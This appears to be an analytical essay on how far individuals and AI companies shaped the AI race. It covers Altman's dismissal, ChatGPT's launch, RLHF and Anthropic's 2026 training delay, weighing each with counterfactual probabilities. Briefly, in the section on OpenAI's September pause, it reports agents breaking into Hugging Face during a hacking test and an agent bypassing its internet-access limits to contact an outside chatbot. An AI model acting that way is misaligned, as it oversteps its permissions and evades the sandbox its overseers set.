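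They could not have done it much earlier. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That changed when several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons. The remaining six then failed to agree on new members. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes Toner's testimony that the board was deadlocked over adding an AI safety expert, and that Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. With one more ally on the board, Altman would still have been outvoted 4–3, but two would have produced a tie. So the directors who left had some influence on the dismissal, though they took no part in it.

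Murati had no vote either, but she may have mattered as much as any director. Like the nurse who warned the surgeon, she could be pivotal by influencing somebody else's decision. In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying and of turning his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what she told him, and that it didn't occur to him to check it with the other people involved.

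The directors also had complaints of their own. McCauley agreed under questioning that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, or about a test of GPT-4 in India that skipped a safety review. After a dinner with investors, D'Angelo asked questions that led the board to discover that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The board would have distrusted Altman even without Murati. But it needed Sutskever's signature to dismiss him, and Sutskever's case relied heavily on her word, so without her the board probably would not have dismissed Altman that November.

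### Why the dismissal failed

The four directors who fired Altman had the formal authority to do so, but he was back within five days. If the outcome is whether someone else was running OpenAI at the end of the month, they had far less power than that authority suggests.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. The threat depended on Nadella's offer, which gave the staff an obvious place to go together, and on their willingness to leave, without which the offer would have mattered little.

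Other investors had no vote, and Lopatto reported from the courtroom that the directors had not consulted them or Microsoft. But the investors could withhold money. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, as well as any loyalty they felt.

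Together, the employees who signed had almost as much influence as they could have had, but no single one was pivotal. If the board would have given way to half the staff (385 people) and exactly 700 signed, another 315 would have had to withdraw before any one signature mattered, so each signatory's degree of responsibility is 1/316.

Part of the threat may have been a bluff. Heath reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of paying employees for their OpenAI shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, and Nadella might have struggled to justify spending about twice that to hire its staff. But the threat could work as long as people believed it, and Sutskever testified that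 he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

His change of mind did not formally decide the matter. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and the other three could have outvoted him. The directors who had dismissed Altman formally brought him back late on Tuesday, when the three finally accepted a deal that required most of them to give up their seats.

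Toner and Murati disagree about what Murati should have done. Murati had given the board much of its evidence, but she soon backed Altman's return and was the first to sign the staff letter. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". On this view, the staff might have accepted the dismissal if Murati had told them about her part in it. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

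Each of these what-ifs suits the person who offers it. Toner's helps explain why her board failed, and Murati's helps justify changing sides. Toner and Murati agree that Murati was pivotal, but there is reason to doubt it. Brockman resigned within hours of the dismissal, hundreds of employees campaigned online for Altman over the weekend, and Nadella supported him throughout. If Altman had a 60% chance of returning with Murati against him and a 90% chance with her help, her leverage was 0.3, a lot for someone without a vote. But he would probably have returned even if she had opposed him.

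### Could a better-prepared board have succeeded?

The directors could also have dismissed Altman differently. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had done wrong, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever himself thinks the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

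Every extra person the directors told would have made a leak more likely. That made it risky to win over Microsoft, publish their evidence and secure Murati's support before they acted, though these now seem the obvious steps to have taken. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, in a form that would disappear, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

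Suppose a secret dismissal had a 10% chance of lasting, and a well-prepared one had a 50% chance if it reached a board vote. Preparation was then the better plan if there was more than a 20% chance of reaching that vote before Altman could stop it. Sutskever, who had worked with Altman for eight years, evidently thought that chance was low.

### If Altman had stayed away

How much this changed the course of AI depends on what OpenAI's researchers would have done under anyone else. Most had said they would follow Altman to Microsoft, an OpenAI investor whose computers they already used, and they could have continued their work there. Musk's lawyers say in a court filing that Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, except for any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do.

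The move would have taken months, and some researchers would have gone to Google or to Musk's company xAI instead, but work on the next models would have continued. The clearest change would have been that a public company controlled the work instead of a nonprofit board.

Sutskever recalls a more radical proposal that weekend, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both. He was "very unhappy" about it, but none of the other directors opposed it, and Toner testified that it was worth considering making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

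A merger of two of the leading AI companies could have had lasting effects, but staff departures might have undone them. Employees who were ready to leave over Altman's dismissal would have had another reason to go, so the merged company might soon have faced a competitor at Microsoft staffed by its own former researchers.

The dismissal did have lasting effects on OpenAI. Three of the four directors who signed it lost their seats, including two who had pressed for closer oversight of safety. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati a few months later, and each started an AI company. They might have left anyway, since Sutskever says he left because he had a new research idea.

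Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, uses Altman's return as evidence that researchers have more power over AI than chief executives do. It quotes one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, which would make them very hard to replace. But the researchers used their power to get a chief executive back, so they evidently thought it mattered who led the company. The essay also concedes that perhaps no employee could stop the release of a dangerous model alone, because the company's leaders control the budget.

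### ChatGPT and the unreleased Claude

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman and his managers made the decision. The board had formal authority over the company but no real authority over this choice, because nobody told the directors beforehand.

In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei says that the company held back an early version of Claude in 2022 because it was worried about starting "an arms race" and not having enough time to build the technology safely. He calls the decision "very commercially expensive". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and NDTV reports that it lost the lead in the market because of the delay.

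Amodei was describing his own company's restraint more than three years later, so his account of the motive deserves some caution. A young company might also have hesitated because it wasn't ready to serve millions of users. The model almost certainly existed, because Anthropic's researchers had published a long paper on training a chat assistant in April 2022.

A chatbot boom may have been coming anyway, because several companies had the technology. Google had a conversational system called LaMDA, which one of its engineers had declared to be conscious. Meta had released a chatbot in August 2022. OpenAI already had a stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, and Altman demonstrated it, GPT-4, at a dinner at Bill Gates's house that month. An unpublished book chapter that Nadella co-wrote describes the dinner.

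Microsoft began negotiating a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. Musk's lawyers claim that Microsoft first wanted OpenAI to show that it could earn $100 million in revenue. They had an interest in making OpenAI look greedy, but their figure matches Murati's notes from September 2022, in which she complained that $100 million in revenue had become the company's most-cited goal. A company under that pressure would probably have launched a popular product before long.

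On the other hand, having the technology had not been enough. Meta's chatbot made little impression. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists, and withdrew it after three days because people showed that it invented facts. Google had kept LaMDA away from most of the public, partly to protect its reputation, and might have done so for much longer if ChatGPT had not become so popular. That popularity surprised even OpenAI's staff.

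If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, there would perhaps have been a 40% chance that another product, most likely one based on GPT-4, would set off a similar boom by the end of March 2023, and a 90% chance by the end of that year. If ChatGPT's release made the boom certain, the decision to release it had leverage of 0.6 over a boom by March but only 0.1 over a boom by December. These are guesses, but anyone who thinks the December leverage was much higher would have to explain why OpenAI would have held GPT-4 back for a year.

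Anthropic's choice can have delayed the boom by only a few months. If it had released Claude in August 2022 and the public had reacted as it later did to ChatGPT, the race would have begun about three months sooner. The delay may also have been shorter than that. Some OpenAI employees had apparently heard what Claude could do, and one sceptic puts the chance that this was a large part of the reason for ChatGPT at about 30%. In that case, Anthropic helped to start the race by building Claude, even though it didn't release it. (The pauses of 2026 raise the same question about how rivals respond.)

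The order of release had a much clearer effect on the companies themselves. OpenAI secured Microsoft's $10 billion within months, and Nadella pressed Altman to add a paid version. Many people came to call any chatbot "ChatGPT". If Anthropic had released its chatbot first, it would have gained some of that money and fame less than two years after its founders left OpenAI. Anthropic therefore had far more influence over who was ahead in 2023 than over whether there was a race.

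### Did research on human feedback speed up AI?

ChatGPT relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Several of the researchers who developed RLHF hoped it would help keep AI systems under human control. If RLHF also set off the chatbot boom, they may have left everyone less time to prepare for more dangerous systems.

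Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, roughly estimates that his years there made powerful AI arrive sooner by days rather than months. He thinks developers could have got much of the same commercial benefit in other ways, and that someone would have tried human feedback soon anyway.

His critics point to ChatGPT's effect on investment. Earlier models could write fluently but often ignored what people asked for. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. If RLHF turned a research tool into a product for the general public, and that product led companies to spend far more on AI, then the method's inventors contributed to that spending and its effects.

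That comparison exaggerates the effect of RLHF, because without it OpenAI could still have trained its models to imitate good answers that people had written. In the same tests, models trained only in that way did better than GPT-3 but worse than those with RLHF. A chatbot with this weaker training might still have been good enough to become popular, but nobody tested that on the public.

The two sides can end up far apart without disagreeing wildly about any one step. The figures below are invented to show how this happens:

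| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner the boom came because of RLHF | 3 months | 12 months |
| Fraction of that gain that carries over to powerful AI | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| One researcher's share of the effect | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of that researcher | About 4 days | 3 months |

Each high figure is at most four times its low figure, but the high final answer is about 25 times the low one. The second row is the hardest to estimate, because extra money speeds up progress only if researchers were short of money, and some of it pays for work that would have happened a year later anyway.

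Some defenders of RLHF researchers complain that such estimates add up to too much. One person credits RLHF with the boom, another the Google executives who decided to respond to ChatGPT, and a third its free, simple website. All three can be right, like the two founders of the $10 million company, but nobody can add the effects together to show that AI would be decades behind without them.

### Simultaneous discovery

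Christiano's belief that someone else would soon have tried RLHF is part of a more general argument about research. When several people are close to the same result, the field might have taken the same course without the person who got there first. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. We should therefore measure a discoverer's influence by how much later someone else would have made the discovery.

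The reply is that two discoverers are still very few. Many seventeenth-century mathematicians had a use for calculus, but only Newton and Leibniz invented it. Few others may have been close, and without those two, it might have taken another generation.

Whether someone else would soon have made the same discovery depends heavily on how many others were close. If five other people each had an independent 20% chance of making it within five years, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). With one such person the chance is 20%, and with 50 success is practically certain.

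Historians can seldom count the people who would have had an idea if someone else hadn't published it first. Anyone who thought of natural selection in the months after Darwin and Wallace's joint announcement in July 1858 would have found it already in print. So the fact that nobody else published the theory before *On the Origin of Species* appeared in November 1859 doesn't show that they were alone, as some have argued. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, had described natural selection in 1831 in the appendix to a book about timber for warships, but hardly anyone noticed. His case suggests that the idea was easier to replace than Darwin's twenty years of evidence for it.

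Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, seems to have depended more on one person. Ralph Hartley had proposed a logarithmic measure of information two decades earlier, and Alan Turing used a similar unit to weigh evidence in wartime codebreaking, but neither had most of Shannon's theory.

By the end of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind had all published work on chat assistants trained with human feedback, but the three groups weren't independent. Christiano's co-authors on an influential 2017 paper about the method included three DeepMind researchers, as well as Amodei and Tom Brown, who later helped to found Anthropic. The use of the method at all three companies in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how soon any of them would have used it without the 2017 paper. Christiano alone may still have been replaceable, since his co-authors could have continued the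 work without him.

### Who brought the laboratories into being?

Some critics make the larger claim that the people most worried about AI helped to create the companies now racing to build it. Altman made much the same claim in 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to bring AGI closer. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind to get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a jibe at a critic, but Altman was well placed to know what had influenced that decision.

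DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to organise. Google bought the company in 2014. Musk testified that he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a "counterweight" to Google because he was worried about its approach to safety. He also persuaded Sutskever to leave Google, which he said was the key moment in the end of his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page (Fortune, 2023). In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, again citing safety. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3, which did at least as much as RLHF to make ChatGPT possible.

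Musk was probably pivotal in the founding of OpenAI. He gave it money, and his name attracted researchers. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* puts the amount at about $38 million. Altman wrote to him in a 2023 email that "i dont think openai would have happened without you". Altman was trying to placate Musk at the time, so he had a reason to overstate Musk's role, but the money and the recruitment are not in dispute.

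It is harder to show that AI would be far behind without OpenAI. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and had more computing power than anyone. But they did not bet as early or as heavily as OpenAI did on making one such model ever larger. People who expected AGI had more reason to make that bet than a company that wanted better translation or advertising.

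The same disagreement applies to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk to a wide audience. One guess is that without them or anyone like them, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind, with different companies leading and less work on safety. Thinking machines were already common in science fiction and philosophy classes, and engineers would have tried larger networks on faster chips anyway.

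On a rival account, this assumes too much. If no one had been aiming at AGI, companies might have treated language models as dull office software for years. By the time they noticed that larger models worked better, chips would have been cheaper and progress would have been faster, with hardly any safety research to draw on. Defenders of the laboratories can therefore argue that worried people made AI come sooner but also made it safer. This is plausible, but it changes much more of history than the minimal rewrite rule allows. It goes well beyond removing one writer, because it removes everyone's concern about AI, including that of Turing, who was writing about machines taking control in 1951.

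Anthropic's supporters use a version of the parade argument when they say that other companies would have built large models anyway. This helps to show that Anthropic has limited influence over whether such models exist, but it doesn't settle what the company is responsible for, just as the presence of a second gunman doesn't excuse the first. The argument is also weaker when there are only three or four leading companies, because each one noticeably increases the pressure on the others.

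### Timing, leadership and how things end

These episodes give fairly good evidence that individuals changed when things happened and which company was ahead. OpenAI's managers brought the chatbot boom forward, probably by months, and Musk made it likely that Google would have a serious rival. In such cases we can look at what competitors had in development, who was negotiating with whom, and what staff said they would do.

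There is much less evidence about how individual choices have affected whether people will keep control of AI. The outcome is still undecided, and even the direction of a choice's effect can be unclear. ChatGPT's release started the AI boom earlier, which gave governments an earlier warning, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety within a year. But the boom also sent far more money into chips and larger models. Even if we knew exactly how many months ChatGPT had sped up the race, we couldn't say whether it had made a catastrophe more or less likely.

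The evidence is also lopsided, because we know about these choices from a lawsuit and because the people involved are famous. A manager who quietly cancelled a project in 2019 might have delayed AI by as much as Anthropic did, and no court records would show it.

But a few months can matter a lot if the leading companies are close together. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is only two months ahead of DeepCent, so a choice made years earlier that shifted either company's progress by three months could have changed which of them had to decide what to do about a system it couldn't trust.

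## What changes when one AI company holds back?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay.

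He called six weeks "very substantial". A day later the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, in which Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect.

### Six weeks or three days

Both figures can be right, because they describe different outcomes. Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between competitors. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than 6–12 months. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay cuts that lead in half.

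Lifland was estimating when AI systems become dangerous. On his figures, postponing the training run by six weeks delays that point by only about 5–7% of that time. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. During those weeks its researchers could still test ideas on small models, prepare better data and train existing models further. When pretraining begins in January, they should have better methods than they had in November.

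AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple ways a pause might work. After resuming, a laboratory might catch up to where it would have been anyway, so the pause causes no delay in the long run. Or it might continue at the old rate from where it stopped, so a six-week pause leaves it six weeks behind. AI Impacts expects the actual result to fall somewhere in between. Lifland's estimate is close to a full catch-up, which is plausible when only one part of the work has stopped.

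AI research also progresses faster than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of the autumn at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the speed, stopping all of Anthropic's research for six weeks would have lost about as much progress as stopping it for twelve weeks a year earlier.

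### Waiting before new models help with research

If AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, a company can slow itself down by limiting how it uses its own models. Anthropic announced such a rule in the same essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could then lengthen. He hopes to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement.

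Lifland estimates how much these waits would delay two milestones. One is the full automation of AI research by a system as good as the best human researchers. The other is a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
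| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day wait has a much larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again to each new model. White-collar automation is delayed more than research automation, presumably because a wait matters more when progress is fast. A two-month-old model is only slightly behind the newest one if models improve slowly, but far behind if they improve every week.

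These estimates rest on strong assumptions. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic continues the experiment throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and nobody has yet seen AI automate AI research, so there is little evidence to check the model against.

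The group's own policy goes much further than Amodei's. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume only as fast as they needed to avoid losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. They believe learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

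The low figure for the training delay doesn't look like simple hostility to Anthropic, though you might expect people with the group's views to find six weeks disappointing. The 14-day rule has a real benefit in the same model, and Lifland welcomes both waits.

### How far one company can move the frontier

So far the question has been how much a leading company slows itself. If the outcome is the date on which *anyone* first builds a system with some dangerous ability, its rivals matter too. Suppose the leader is on course to build such a system *g* weeks before the next developer. If the leader delays by *d* weeks, the date on which the system first exists moves by

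min(*d*, *g*)

weeks, which means whichever is smaller. A six-week delay moves the date by six weeks if the next developer is three months behind, but by only two weeks if it is two weeks behind. If the company that holds back is not in the lead, the date doesn't move at all.

It is often hard to say who is in the lead, or by how much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, part of his newsletter on AI, describes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam that puts Claude models well below OpenAI's on this index until Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, moved narrowly ahead. By September, Epoch AI gave the highest score to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On these figures the lead changed hands twice in about five months. (Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that Naam's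 comparison means much.)

Epoch AI also estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a one-point lead equals a little under four weeks of progress. If a company with that lead lost six weeks, it would fall behind, but the frontier would be delayed by less than four weeks.

Competitors kept releasing models while Anthropic held back in the autumn of 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. If Google was already ahead in the ways that matter, Anthropic's delay could not have directly affected the frontier.

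An estimate has to average over these possibilities. Suppose there was a 40% chance that Anthropic led by at least six weeks, a 20% chance that it led by two weeks, and a 40% chance that it was behind. A delay that actually set Anthropic back six weeks would then move the frontier by an average of 2.8 weeks (0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 2). If Lifland is right and Anthropic loses only two or three days, both leads are longer than that, so the average would be between one and two days.

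The formula assumes that the next developer carries on as before. To allow for a reaction, let *r* be the number of weeks by which that developer's own date slips for each week the leader holds back. The frontier then moves by

min(*d*, *g* + *r·d*)

Here is what happens with a delay of six weeks and a gap of two:

| How the next developer reacts | *r* | When the system first exists |
|---|---|---|
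| Speeds up, seeing a chance to take the lead | −1/2 | 1 week earlier |
| Carries on as before | 0 | 2 weeks later |
| Slows down somewhat | 1/2 | 5 weeks later |
| Holds back for just as long | 1 | 6 weeks later |

The same decision by the same company can therefore speed up the frontier slightly or slow it by the full six weeks.

A follower may slow down without choosing to, as Kokotajlo expects China to do if American progress slows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. The laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones (*distillation*) and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is 6–7 months behind American AI but would be 13–14 months behind without this help. If American companies withheld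 new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

This matters for the law Amodei wants because, if every American company has to wait, the next developer free to carry on is probably Chinese. Lifland estimates a delay of 3.5–5 months to white-collar automation, which would leave 1–2.5 months of a six-month lead even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all.

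### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic gave up some of its lead in 2026 by keeping a finished model from the public, as it had done with Claude in 2022. It first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse by hackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that until then only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them.

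Mythos was dangerous because it could find and exploit software flaws that nobody knew about. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought a public release would have given attackers ways into essentially all the software on Earth. Anthropic instead gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so they could repair their systems first.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos delayed public access to a model that already existed. Anthropic's researchers presumably had the model throughout, so the decision did little to slow AI research inside the company. The delay may have slowed research elsewhere, if competitors would have learned from a public version.

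For computer security, though, a four-month delay could help a lot if somebody uses the time. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws in software. Supporters of an early release could have predicted that somebody else would build such a system. But the partners had been using Mythos since April to find and fix flaws, which gave them up to six months before attackers could get a comparable tool elsewhere.

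Amodei says that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) gives some support for this. It includes a ranking from April in which Anthropic's best public model trailed Google's and OpenAI's. The unreleased Mythos beat their models on nearly every benchmark Anthropic reported, but buyers had to choose from the public models.

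A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough chips. R&D World points out that the company was already restricting some uses of Claude and that its service was often unreliable. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* also asks whether talk of danger was a cover for a shortage of computing power. Anthropic could have had both motives. But if it could not have served Mythos to the public before June anyway, its caution changed less than Amodei suggests. Even with the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

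### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI held back in 2026 after its systems misbehaved. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing them and running them with tools. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

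Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google's Gemini 4 models started to appear in mid-October. Both companies must have begun work on these models long before OpenAI's pause, so the releases don't show that either company sped up to exploit it. There is also no sign that Google slowed down.

Anthropic delayed its own training run in the following weeks. Amodei doesn't say that OpenAI's pause influenced him, but it would have meant that Anthropic lost less ground by delaying. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, guesses that OpenAI lost about as much time that autumn as Anthropic did. If each lost six weeks, the gap between them stayed the same. In the simple model, the frontier is then delayed by six weeks or by their lead over Google, whichever is smaller.

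OpenAI paused after a serious and embarrassing failure, and most people who might have run the company would probably have done the same. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's delay followed no particular incident, so it is more likely to have depended on who was in charge.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies have rules about when to hold back that depend partly on what rivals do. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous, allowed the company to lower those safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

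A new version in February 2026 went further. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI that it dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that the company will slow down seriously only if the whole industry does. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

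OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 likewise allows the company to relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

A clause like this gives the least careful company leverage over the others. Suppose three companies each keep a costly safeguard on condition that the others do. If one drops it, the other two may drop it too, and none of them has broken a promise.

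If two companies each promise to pause as soon as the other does, either can bring about a joint pause by stopping first, provided the other keeps its word. But if neither will stop first, both continue even though both would prefer to stop. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic would never have to keep its June 2026 slowdown pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same. By that standard, the November delay is a real change, because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else to agree.

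Amodei also says in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition depends on a judgment about the technology rather than on competitors, but he gives no test that outsiders could use to determine when Anthropic should have reached that judgment.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Much of the case for carrying on rests on this argument, which combines a prediction about what other people will do with a claim about what follows morally.

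The claim that someone else will build it anyway is usually incomplete, because they might build it years later, or more safely, or only because the first company had shown how. GLM-5.3 supports the claim for systems that are good at hacking, since it nearly caught up with Anthropic's first Mythos-class models within about eight months. ChinaTalk's estimate weakens it, because following American laboratories seems to close about half the gap that Chinese ones would otherwise have to make up. If China does build what an American company builds, that may be partly a result of the company's own work.

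The claim can also be true of each company but false of all of them together. Suppose only three companies could build a dangerous system within the next ten years. Each can truthfully say that if it refused, the others would go ahead. Yet if all three refused, nobody would build it for a decade. Like the voters in the 11–0 election, none of them can change the result alone. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, since two others would also have to refuse.

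The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral step in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but says someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thought such arguments were disreputable but surprisingly hard to refute.

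Part of Glover's answer concerns harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that tiny harms still count. His reasoning applies to an AI company that says its contribution to the race is too small to matter, because several such contributions can together make the race much faster.

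The weapons scientist claims that somebody else would make his contribution if he didn't. The bandits don't show that he is wrong, because their example is about contributions that are small. To answer him, we have to ask what else his choice affects. If he takes the job, he may make it look respectable, which draws in others, and he gives up any chance to campaign against the work. If he refuses, the post may stay empty for months or go to someone less able. These side effects are often the only effects his choice has, so it would be careless to ignore them.

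Some people would refuse to take part whatever the side effects. Glover discusses a line from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was wary of this as a general rule, since refusing to take part doesn't help the victims if the same harm happens anyway. Derek Parfit's later view, that blame depends on what people intend and expect, offers a middle course. On this view, a company that builds a dangerous system purely for profit can't excuse itself by saying that a competitor would have done the same.

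Anthropic's argument is different, because the company claims that it would make things better. Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of this kind of case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with more enthusiasm. Williams objected that if George had to think only about the results, his deepest convictions would count for too little. Someone who judges by results should tell George to take the job, if the facts are as described.

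RogerDearnaley illustrates the same idea with hypothetical numbers. If there is an 80% chance of things going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance when a competitor does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

But Anthropic can't choose to be the only developer. Suppose it has a 40% chance of getting there first if it stays in the race. The chance of a good result is then 68% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60% if it drops out. That eight-point gain assumes that the race would be just as fast and reckless without Anthropic. If the pressure of one more strong competitor lowers the chance of a good result by ten points whoever wins, staying in gives 58%, and Anthropic would do better to leave. The disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is therefore mostly about how much its presence adds to the pressure and how much it improves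 what the others do.

### The Race to the Top

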